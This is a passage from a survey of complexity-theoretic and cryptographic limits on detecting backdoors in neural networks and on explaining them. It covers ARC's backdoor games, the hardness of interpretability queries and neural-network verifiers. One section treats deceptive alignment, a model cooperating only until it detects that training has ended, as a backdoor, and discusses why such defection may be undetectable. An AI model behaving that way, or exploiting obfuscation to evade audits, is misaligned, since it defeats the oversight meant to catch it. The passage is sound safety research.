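How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number d such that the functions in the class can produce all 2ᵈ patterns of outputs on some set of d inputs. The class in the last example has a VC dimension of 1, since no function in it outputs 1 on two different inputs. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is close to the number of parameters.

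Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, and only then. More precisely, the best defender's chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε, and a good attacker can hold it to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. It never needs to fall below one half. With a VC dimension of one million, the bounds are:

| Disagreement rate ε | Defender can win at least | Attacker can hold the defender to |
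|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |

For a class with a VC dimension of 100 billion, the disagreement rates would have to be 100,000 times lower to give the same percentages.

The defender combines distillation, which here means training a new model on the answers of the model under suspicion, with ensembling. The defender labels random inputs with the given function and uses them to predict what the original function would answer on the input in question. After repeating this many times with new samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects if it disagrees with the given function. When ε is one in a billion, each sample can contain about 200 million inputs and still have at most a one-in-five chance of including any on which f and f* disagree. With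 that many examples, the best learning method for a class with d = 1,000,000 errs on at most 0.5 per cent of inputs. The majority vote keeps an occasional bad sample from deciding the result.

The attacker's bound uses d inputs on which the class contains a function for every pattern of answers. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs a probability of ε each and the last one the rest. Changing the answer on a single input gives another function in the class that looks just as ordinary as the original, so when one of the rare inputs comes up, the defender can only guess. This happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and half of those guesses are wrong.

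Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who, instead of learning a new function, picks a random one from the neighbourhood of the given function and checks whether the two agree on the input. This works almost as well as learning. Both methods are a form of regularisation, in that the defender replaces a suspiciously unusual function with a more typical one that behaves similarly.

### Defence with limited computing power

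The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. An efficient defence must run in polynomial time, but it only has to work when ε is below one over some polynomial in n and in the reciprocal of the allowed failure rate. Many classes have an efficient defence because they are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that an efficient algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation. Christiano and colleagues replace the slow method with such an algorithm, which makes the same voting procedure efficient.

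The reverse does not hold, because some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of 2ⁿ random functions, because their outputs follow no pattern. But any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible f* to choose and the defender can accept everything. This example is artificial, partly because random functions have no compact description. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would work instead.

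Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result leads to another check or to a "leaf" that contains the output. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. If ε is below one in ten billion, the defender can be right 99 per cent of the time by rejecting any input for which the tree checks 17 or more different bits.

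A leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If f and f* disagree at the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. These inputs are too common unless at least one of the leaves is very deep. The original tree has only 1,000 leaves, and each leaf that deep receives less than a hundred-thousandth of the inputs, so a random input has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching one. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

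This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no random examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because the defender looks at how the function computes its answer on the given input. It proves, in a limited case, that a defender can do something faster by reading a model's internals than by learning from its behaviour.

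Extending this to richer classes is difficult. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula whose trigger escapes a test that looks for gates receiving an unusual combination of signals. The formula differs from a simple one on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, yet on random inputs every combination of signals occurs at every gate at least one eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on, so a defender might have to rewrite formulas before inspecting them.

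### A class that nobody can defend efficiently

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. A puncturable version also lets someone make a restricted key that works everywhere except at one chosen input. The true output there still looks random to whoever holds the restricted key.

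The argument uses three obfuscated circuits. The original f computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. An intermediate circuit uses the key restricted at x* and stores the correct answer for x*, which is a single bit, separately. The backdoored f* differs from the intermediate circuit only in that the stored bit is wrong. Since f and the intermediate circuit agree on every input, obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from telling them apart. To tell the intermediate circuit from f*, a defender would have to predict the pseudorandom function at the one input where the restricted key doesn't help. An efficient defender therefore cannot distinguish f from f*, even when given the trigger.

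The two functions disagree on one input in 2ⁿ, which is far below the statistical threshold, so a defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from obfuscation. However, the original function in the proof gives answers that look random, which makes it very unlike anything a customer would want. The theorem rules out a defence that works for all circuits, but there may be one for the circuits that people actually use. It is not known whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with n.

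### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues became interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input that reveals that training is over. Ordinary training takes the place of an outside attacker.

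ARC argues that ε would have to be small in this case. If developers use about as many training examples as the model has parameters, a model that misbehaved much more often than 1/d would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it. The argument is less reassuring at a rate of about 1/d, because the model might misbehave only once in training, and that rate can be high enough that the defender in the game can do no better than guess.

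ARC draws four conclusions from its own theorems and those of Goldwasser and colleagues. In the worst case, it is computationally infeasible to detect a deceptive model statically, or to detect at run time the moment when it stops cooperating. In practice, regularisation may make it possible to detect that moment, or to change the model so that it is no longer deceptive. Knowledge of how developers trained the model might make run-time detection feasible even in the worst case.

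Both ARC and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the analogy. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training, so it would not be random. Distillation plus ensembling works in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to affect the new samples, but a new model that learned in the same way as a deceptive one might become deceptive for the same reasons. Other kinds of regularisation could favour deception if pursuing a goal strategically is a simpler or more general solution than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences are more likely to carry over to deceptive models, because a defender might recognise the process by which the model concludes that training has ended. So far, they have few examples of such defences.

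The flaw weakens the encouraging results more than the discouraging one. The theorem about circuits would still hold, because giving the attacker more control over the trigger can only make defence harder. The theorem's weakness is that it assumes an attacker who obfuscates deliberately. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce such precise obfuscation, but finds a looser kind plausible. To bring the game closer to the real problem, ARC suggests replacing the random trigger with one that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, limiting the attacker's computing power, or letting the defender watch the attacker's computation.

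## The case from the complexity of explanation queries

The hardness results so far depend on someone who wants to hide something, either a supplier with a secret key or an attacker who obfuscates a circuit. Another argument is that explaining a network's output can take an infeasible amount of computation even if nobody has hidden anything in the network and every weight is visible.

Barceló and colleagues use this difficulty to compare models. They define one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given explanation query, if the query falls into a lower complexity class for the first. They wanted to see whether this definition agrees with common beliefs, such as the belief that decision trees are easier to understand than neural networks. They do not claim that it is the right notion of interpretability.

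### Three queries about one output

The majority function of three bits returns 1 if at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. It returns 1 on the input (1, 1, 0), and we can ask why in several ways.

A sufficient reason is a set of input bits whose values fix the output whatever the other bits are. Here the smallest is {x₁, x₂}, because two ones already make a majority. No single bit is enough. If we keep only x₁ = 1, the output changes when the other two bits are both 0, and if we keep only x₃ = 0, even more settings of the other two bits change it.

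The smallest change that flips the output has size one. Changing x₁ to 0 gives (0, 1, 0), which has a single 1, and changing x₂ also flips the output. Changing x₃ leaves the output the same.

Counting completions means fixing some of the input bits and counting how many ways of filling in the rest make the output 1. With x₁ fixed at 1, the completions are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). All but the first make the output 1, so the count is three out of four.

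For a rejected loan application, the corresponding answers would be the facts that settled the decision, the smallest change that would get the loan approved, and the network's approval rate among applicants who share certain facts. We can find all of these by hand for a three-bit input, but each extra bit doubles the number of sets of bits that could be a reason.

### How the difficulty depends on the model

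Barceló and colleagues worked out the complexity of these queries for three kinds of model. A perceptron is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Majority is an example, since it returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. A multilayer perceptron has layers of ReLU neurons before the final threshold. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may rejoin. No path in it checks the same bit twice.

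| Query | Decision diagrams | Single perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first two rows refer to yes-or-no versions of the queries, such as whether a sufficient reason with at most k bits exists.

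The queries in the first three rows are easy for perceptrons because each input bit contributes to the sum independently of the others. We can therefore rank the bits by how strongly their current values support the output. Changing bits from the top of the ranking down flips the output with the fewest changes, and fixing bits in the same order while the rest vary gives the smallest sufficient reason. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one bit can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists in general.

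The table is consistent with the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than the other two kinds of model, but it does not show which of those two is easier to interpret. One query is NP-complete even for decision trees, a standard example of a transparent model. It is quick to check whether a given set of bits fixes the tree's output, but there may be far too many sets to check.

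Counting, in the last row, is #P-complete for perceptrons because it includes the problem of counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. But an efficient method exists if the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and the count is easy to approximate whatever the weights. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, multilayer perceptrons allow neither an efficient exact method for small weights nor an efficient approximation to within a percentage of the count itself. An auditor who only wants the approved share of completions to within about one percentage point can still run the network on 10,000 random completions. Sampling fails when the auditor needs to distinguish zero approved completions from one in 2³⁰⁰, which is the case that matters for rare misbehaviour.

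### A proof that smallest changes are hard to find

Suppose a museum can place cameras only where corridors meet or end. It wants to use as few cameras as possible while covering at least one end of every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

Each possible camera position has a variable that is 1 if it has a camera and 0 otherwise. Each corridor has a clause, "x_u or x_v", where u and v are its two ends. A ReLU network built like the one for satisfiability can output 1 if all the clauses hold and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for the all-zeros input, which means no cameras. The smallest change to this input that flips the output gives the smallest set of cameras that covers every corridor. An efficient method for finding the smallest change for every network would therefore solve every vertex cover problem efficiently.

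The network in this proof is easy to understand in the ordinary sense. It contains a list of corridors and checks that each has a camera. Someone who knew this would fully understand how the network works but might still be unable to find the smallest change. Some precise questions about a network therefore remain hard however well one understands it, so the hardness of a query does not by itself show that the network is opaque.

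All the hardness results for multilayer perceptrons in the table hold even for a small, fixed number of layers. To separate shallow networks from deep ones, Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale, which measures how the difficulty of finding a change grows with the number of bits it may alter. On that scale, the problem is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the weights do not have too many digits and that the levels of the scale are distinct, as theorists believe. The theorem compares 3t + 3 layers with 9t + 27, so it does not separate 6 layers from 12. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

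### Queries about the inside of a network

Researchers look for subcircuits to learn how a network gets from input to output, which an explanation in terms of inputs does not reveal. The 2025 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham is the first systematic study of how hard subcircuits are to find. It builds on Adolfi's doctoral thesis and on a 2024 conference paper by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*.

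A small network for the majority function can illustrate their main definitions. It has a hidden neuron for each pair of inputs:

h₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₁₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1)

h₂₃ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The output is 1 if h₁₂ + h₁₃ + h₂₃ is at least 1. Every subcircuit below keeps the input and output neurons, so subcircuits differ only in which hidden neurons they include.

A sufficient subcircuit gives the same output as the whole network after we remove everything else. At (1, 1, 0), h₁₂ is sufficient by itself. A necessary subcircuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient subcircuit, and h₁₂ is also necessary at (1, 1, 0). The ablation query is to find a set of neurons whose removal changes the output, such as h₁₂ here. Clamping is similar but fixes the chosen neurons at some value instead of removing them. In patching, we run the network on one input but give some neurons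 their values from a second input, so that the output becomes the one for the second input. On (0, 0, 0) the network returns 0, but if we copy in the value of h₁₂ from (1, 1, 0), it returns 1.

These notions differ at (1, 1, 1), where each of the three hidden neurons is sufficient alone, but a necessary subcircuit must contain all three, as must any set whose removal changes the output. Such redundancy makes a sufficient subcircuit easier to find but less informative, because there are several equally good candidates and each leaves out the others.

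Each of these queries has a local form, about one or a few given inputs, and a global form, about every possible input. The neuron h₁₂ is locally sufficient at (1, 1, 0) but not at (1, 0, 1), and the only globally sufficient subcircuit contains all three hidden neurons.

A subcircuit is minimal if removing any part of it destroys the property we want, though the network may contain a smaller subcircuit with the same property. Adolfi and colleagues also define a much weaker condition, quasi-minimality, which requires only that we know at least one neuron in the subcircuit whose removal would destroy the property. Many of the other neurons may be superfluous.

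| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subcircuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| The same, and minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Necessary subcircuit of limited size | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Ablation or clamping of a limited number of neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Patching of a limited number of neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
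| Number of sufficient subcircuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient subcircuit of any size | P | Open |
| Quasi-minimal patching of any size | P | Open |

"NP-hard, in Σ2p" means that nobody has located the problem more exactly between those two levels.

### Small subcircuits and approximate answers

Even if a behaviour depends on only a few neurons, as researchers often hope, those neurons are not in general easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient subcircuit is W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weights and biases, and the subcircuit's depth, width and size are all small. They prove similar results, with slightly different lists of small parameters, for the necessary, ablation, clamping and patching queries.

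The proof for sufficient subcircuits builds a network from a group of people and their friendships. A single input neuron switches on one neuron for each person. Each friendship has a neuron that fires only if the neurons for both friends do. The output is 1 if at least 45 friendship neurons fire. Ten people can have at most 45 friendships among them, and only if they are all friends with one another. The smallest subcircuit that could keep the output at 1 therefore has 57 neurons: ten for people, 45 for friendships, and one each for the input and output. Finding a subcircuit of that size means finding ten mutual friends.

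This network has four layers no matter how many people there are. With 1,000 people, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ groups of four to try and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. W[1]-hardness suggests that this kind of growth is unavoidable.

If the depth and width of the whole network are both small, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the network then has so few neurons that we can try every subset. A more useful exception is the robustness query, in which an auditor already has a list of suspect neurons and wants to know whether removing up to k of them would change the output on a given input. The time this takes grows steeply with the length of the list but not with the size of the network. A list of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which are easy to check even in a very large network.

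Finding a subcircuit that is close to the smallest is also hard. For the sufficient, necessary, ablation, clamping and patching queries, Adolfi and colleagues rule out any efficient method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also rule out methods that can get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, in exchange for more computing time. Finally, they rule out three kinds of probabilistic method: those that are wrong in only a small number of cases, those that are right with high probability in every case, and those that are always right and nearly always fast.

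These results have limits. A method could be wrong in more than "a small number" of cases and still be right about the great majority of networks. For sufficient subcircuits, the proofs also do not exclude an efficient method that always finds one at most twice the minimum size. For necessary subcircuits, ablation and clamping, they exclude efficient methods that guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum.

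### What an efficient method can find

Removing neurons one at a time, and keeping each removal that leaves the output unchanged, may not produce a minimal subcircuit because neurons can cancel each other out. Removing either of two neurons might change the output while removing both does not, so the procedure can stop at a subcircuit that contains a smaller sufficient one. It is an open problem whether an efficient method can find a minimal sufficient subcircuit of any size, even for one input.

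A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so if the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, at least one removal must change the output from right to wrong. A binary search can find such a removal. It tests the network with the first half of the neurons removed, then continues in the later half of the sequence if the output is still right and in the earlier half if it is not. Repeated halving takes about 20 runs for a network of a million neurons.

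The result depends heavily on the order of removal. In the majority network at (1, 1, 0), removing h₁₃ and h₂₃ first leaves h₁₂ alone, which is the best possible answer. If h₁₂ comes first in the order, the method returns the entire network and reports that h₁₂ matters. That is true, and perhaps useful to someone who wants to change the output, but it is not a short explanation. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to choose a better order, but this does not guarantee anything about the size of the result.

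They think existing tools already solve this easier problem. A well-known automated method, which Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023, removes components one at a time, provided that each removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subcircuits. That would help explain why such tools often return superfluous neurons and why their results vary so much between tasks and settings.

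Another tractable query is to find "gnostic" neurons, which respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example without it. An auditor who has both sets of examples can find these neurons by running the network on every example and recording which neurons meet the condition.

### Why every input is harder than one

Running a subcircuit once and comparing its output with the network's shows whether it is sufficient for one input. The local query is therefore in NP, and satisfiability solvers can help with it. Checking a subcircuit globally requires establishing that no input makes it disagree with the network, which takes a coNP check for each candidate.

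The proof that the global query is Σ2p-complete uses a problem that resembles shortening a rulebook. Each rule covers certain situations, and together the rules cover all of them. The problem is to find the fewest rules that still cover every situation. Proposing a shorter rulebook doesn't give us a quick way to confirm that it is complete, since a single uncovered situation would make it incomplete. In the corresponding network, each rule has its own neurons, and a globally sufficient subcircuit can leave out a rule's neurons only if the remaining rules still cover every situation.

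Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that other global queries are also harder than their local versions, but they prove a gap only for sufficient subcircuits. They argue that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subcircuit matches the network on the test data but fails elsewhere. These illusions can be explained without complexity theory, because agreement on a few inputs doesn't imply agreement on the rest. But the theorem implies that checking more carefully may not be a practical remedy, at least for some networks.

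*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the earlier work on single outputs to a model's behaviour as a whole. A global sufficient reason is a set of input bits whose values always determine the output. For majority, the set must contain all three bits, because when any two differ, the third decides the output. More generally, a bit can be left out only if it never affects the output, so the explanation often lists nearly every bit and is not very informative.

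### Explanations that hold on average

Instead of requiring that the chosen bits always fix the output, we can require only that they make it sufficiently likely. For a single output, this relaxation makes the problem harder. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, trace the difficulty to monotonicity, the property that fixing more inputs never lowers an explanation's score.

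The majority function, with all inputs equally likely, illustrates the problem. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the output is still 1 if we keep the listed bits of (1, 1, 0) and choose the rest at random. For the last column, we do the same with every possible starting input and average the chance that the output stays the same.

| Bits kept | At (1, 1, 0) | Average over all inputs |
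|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| x₃ | 25% | 62.5% |
| x₁ | 75% | 62.5% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 50% | 75% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% | 75% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

At (1, 1, 0), keeping x₃ lowers the chance from 50 to 25 per cent, because x₃ = 0 counts against the output we want to explain. When keeping a bit can lower the chance, dropping one bit at a time may miss a smaller explanation that requires dropping several at once. Finding even a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, although the strict version, with no probabilities, takes polynomial time.

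The averages in the last column never fall as we keep more bits, a property called monotonicity, although keeping a bit can lower the score at a single input. The gains also never shrink, which is called supermodularity: the first bit adds 12.5 points, the second 12.5 and the third 25. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that global scores for sufficient reasons have both properties and that local scores have neither. Global scores for changes that alter the output are also monotone, but their gains never grow, a property called submodularity.

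As a result, an efficient method can find a minimal global explanation of the averaged kind for decision trees. The same holds for neural networks, or any other model, if the average is over a fixed dataset. With such a dataset, an efficient method can also come within a constant factor of the smallest explanation. For local explanations, the corresponding problems are NP-hard, and no efficient method can guarantee any bounded factor. For subcircuits, by contrast, the global query was harder than the local one, because it was strict and had to hold for every input, whereas an averaged query tolerates exceptions.

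The method that provides these guarantees for neural networks uses only the network's outputs on the dataset, not its weights. A backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the data therefore has no effect on the result, and one whose trigger appears once in 10,000 entries hardly changes the average. Detailed data can also make an explanation succeed trivially. If no two applicants in the dataset have exactly the same income, income alone gets a perfect score, because the only applicant who matches on income is the one being explained. These explanations may be useful summaries of how a model treats a population, but they do not replace the strict queries when the concern is a rare event.

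### Networks designed to be explained

The other way round the hardness results is to restrict the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that give each input its own small subnetwork and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A yes-or-no decision is yes if the total is at least zero. The inputs can be any real numbers. A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs that, when fixed at their present values, guarantees the decision as long as the other inputs stay within a chosen distance of theirs.

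Suppose the total is 7, and moving the four inputs within their permitted ranges could lower it by up to 6, 2, 2 and 2. A standard method tries to release the inputs one at a time. If it starts with the first, the total could fall to 1, and releasing any other input as well could take it below zero, so the other three inputs stay in the explanation. This explanation is minimal but not the smallest. Keeping only the first input is enough, because releasing the other three can lower the total by at most 6.

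The additive structure makes the smallest explanation easy to find. As with a perceptron, we calculate how far each subnetwork's value could move towards changing the decision, rank the inputs by that distance, and keep as few as possible from the top. The ranking needs only bounds tight enough to put the inputs in order. Each subnetwork is small and has a single input, so we can calculate the bounds in parallel. A binary search then finds how many inputs to keep.

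With 1,000 inputs, the search needs about ten calls to a verification tool. For a general network, finding a minimal explanation takes about 1,000 calls, each of which solves an NP-hard problem, and finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many. In experiments, the new method found smaller explanations than existing methods did and took much less time, even though the existing methods looked only for minimal explanations.

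People usually interpret these models by plotting each subnetwork's output at a sample of points. The formal method avoids two mistakes that this can cause. Users may miss a sharp dip between two sampled points, and they can easily overlook the combined effect of several inputs. In a model trained on home-credit data, for example, a user might conclude from the plots that one input was enough to guarantee a positive answer, when small changes in either of two others could reverse it.

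However, an additive model cannot represent interactions between its inputs. For example, no additive model can return yes exactly when two bits differ. The totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both have to be at least zero, and the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) both below zero, but the two pairs of totals have the same sum. An additive model would have to treat each input independently even when the effect of one depends on another, as the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

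## The reply that worst-case proofs say little about typical networks

An additive model is easy to explain because its designer ruled out interactions between inputs. Ordinary networks might also be easy to explain, even without that restriction, if training never produces networks like the hard ones in the proofs. On this view, the hardness theorems are correct, but an auditor can learn very little from them.

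A worst-case proof only has to show that some networks are hard to analyze, and it usually constructs those networks by hand. The networks in the proofs by Adolfi and colleagues and by Barceló and colleagues encode graph problems, such as finding a clique (a set of nodes that are all connected to each other) or checking a vertex cover (a set of nodes that touches every edge). Nobody trains networks like these, and the networks that auditors examine may have nothing in common with them. A blunter version of the objection is that the set of all possible networks is so broad that it was bound to include some hard cases.

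Hardness results also describe how the work grows with input size, while every actual network has a fixed size. For any single question about a single network, some fast program simply prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. So no theorem of this kind can show that one particular network is hard to read. The labels "exponential" and "efficient" can also mislead at realistic sizes. For an input of size n = 1,000, an exponential method that takes 2^(n/50) steps needs about a million steps, while an "efficient" polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰.

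### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Chip designers check circuits with satisfiability solvers, which can handle formulas with millions of variables. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable and computes which other values the guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that forbids the combination of guesses responsible, and a single added clause can eliminate an enormous number of cases. A random formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses has far too many inputs to try one by one, but a solver on a laptop usually finishes in seconds.

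The same solvers fail on some formulas that look much easier. For example, a formula can encode the claim that 30 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 29 holes. The claim is obviously false and the formula has only 870 variables, but the solvers' style of reasoning needs exponentially many steps to refute it. The solvers' success depends on whether a formula has structure they can use, and formulas from chip design often do.

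Training is another example. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers still train networks with billions of weights, but they solve an easier problem, because they use far more neurons than the task strictly needs and accept any weights that work well enough. The equivalent in interpretability would be to accept a subcircuit much larger than the smallest one, which efficient methods can already find. Training is therefore good evidence that a relaxed version of a hard problem can be easy, but much weaker evidence that the original can be.

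### What verifiers can do

Verification is a closer test, because the problem is known to be NP-complete and most of the networks tested were trained for real tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed in July. In each case, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove that the property holds for every input in some region or produce an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, which its makers built in two months by having Claude write the code, settled 3,108.

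The tasks include the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues worked on in 2017. Some of those checks originally took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

The best tools first calculate the range of values that each neuron can receive. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The value inside the brackets is then between 2 and 4, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the tool can treat the neuron as linear. Only "unstable" neurons, whose range includes both positive and negative values, require separate cases. If 280 of a network's 300 neurons are stable, at most 2²⁰ cases (about a million) remain instead of 2³⁰⁰.

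The winner's results on six of the benchmark sets show where this works best:

| What the networks do | Inputs | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Certify that a control system stays safe | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generate road scenes | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classify small images, with short time limits | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classify images into 100 categories | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
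| Classify images, after training for provable robustness | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

Size is not the main obstacle, since some of the networks that generate road scenes have tens of millions of parameters, though only five inputs. The last two rows look bad partly because the people who proposed those sets left out many easy cases. On the full collection behind the last row, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks (5 per cent), with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Widening one kind of network in that collection raised the share of failures from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, but widening another kind made no difference.

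These results support the reply, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The image-classifying transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the tasks for image classifiers typically allow only slight changes to a given picture. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have to cover every possible input. The control-system tasks come closest to that, with at most six input variables.

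A verifier's failures are also easier to detect than those of a tool for finding subcircuits. A verifier that cannot settle a question runs out of time, so its user knows that the question is still open. If it reports a violation, anyone can check by running the network, and Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to supply checkable proofs when they find no violation. A tool that removes neurons from a network always returns some subcircuit, with no warning if a far smaller one exists.

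### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason to expect trained networks to be understandable. Networks generalise, meaning that they do well on data they have never seen. They can do this only by picking up regularities in their training data, which come from regularities in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect a network that generalises to contain structure, in the sense that a description of how it works can be much shorter than a list of everything it does. They want explanations to match this structure at each layer, not just give the same outputs.

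Their central conjecture is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything that matters to such a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp however well explained.

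Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They limit it to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave others to define. They say that if even the weak form is false, people who study the mechanisms inside networks should consider doing something else.

The principle and the hardness theorems could both be true, because the principle is about whether an understandable explanation exists and the theorems are about how long it takes to find one. For example, the output of a pseudorandom generator has a very short description, the seed and the generator's program, and a patient person could follow every step. But if the generator is secure, no efficient method can recover the seed from the output. The principle doesn't rule out that a network's short description is just as hard to find.

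Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this. They write that no general algorithm can feasibly find explanations that are best for every network, kind of data and purpose. Researchers have to begin with assumptions about what networks are like. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, are a popular tool for separating a network's internal signals into individual concepts. Anyone who uses one assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time and that the network represents each one linearly.

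### Naming the structure

Adolfi and colleagues make much the same demand. They agree that trained networks could have internal structure that makes subcircuits easy to find, in which case general-purpose heuristics might work well. But they want researchers to identify that structure so they can design methods around it and prove when those methods work. Until then, they think worst-case analysis is the right place to start, because it establishes what is possible without extra assumptions.

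A search through a vast number of options can be easy if the problem has the right structure. Suppose we want to connect 50 towns as cheaply as possible, and could build a road between any two of them. There are more than 10⁸¹ ways to do it without a superfluous road, yet we can find the cheapest by repeatedly building the cheapest road that joins two groups of towns not yet connected. A large number of possible subcircuits therefore does not prove that searching them is hard, and the theorems do not rely on that number.

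The parameterised results of Adolfi and colleagues rule out the obvious candidates for a helpful structure: shallowness, small weights, and small numbers of inputs and outputs, even in combination. Redundancy might still help, because if a network contained a great many good subcircuits, a search with little guidance would soon find one. An auditor could try to establish this by counting the good subcircuits, but that is hard too. Whether trained networks contain many of them remains an open question.

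Considering only realistic inputs does not make the problem easier in general either. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that have to hold only for inputs resembling the data the model is meant for. For multilayer perceptrons, explanation queries stay in the same complexity class as they do without this restriction. This is still a worst-case result, because it restricts the inputs and not the networks.

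Adolfi and colleagues add that the experimental evidence so far counts against a helpful structure, because existing tools often return subcircuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. But the tools could equally be at fault. The candidate structures that Adolfi and colleagues' parameterised theorems rule out are nearly all measures of size, such as depth or the largest weight, and none describes the pattern that training leaves in the weights. The success of verifiers depends on such a pattern, the share of neurons that are stable over a region of inputs, and nobody has proved that training must produce it.

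The reply therefore works well against query complexity results when the query concerns one input to an ordinarily trained network. Many of these queries are NP-complete, so an auditor can translate them for a satisfiability solver and try to solve them. The reply works less well for strict queries about all inputs, such as finding a small subcircuit that is sufficient on every input, because that translation is no longer available.

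### Networks that someone chose to be hard

The cryptographic theorems are different because they apply to typical networks from a source that an adversary has chosen. The fact that most other networks are easy to read does not help an auditor who receives a network from that source.

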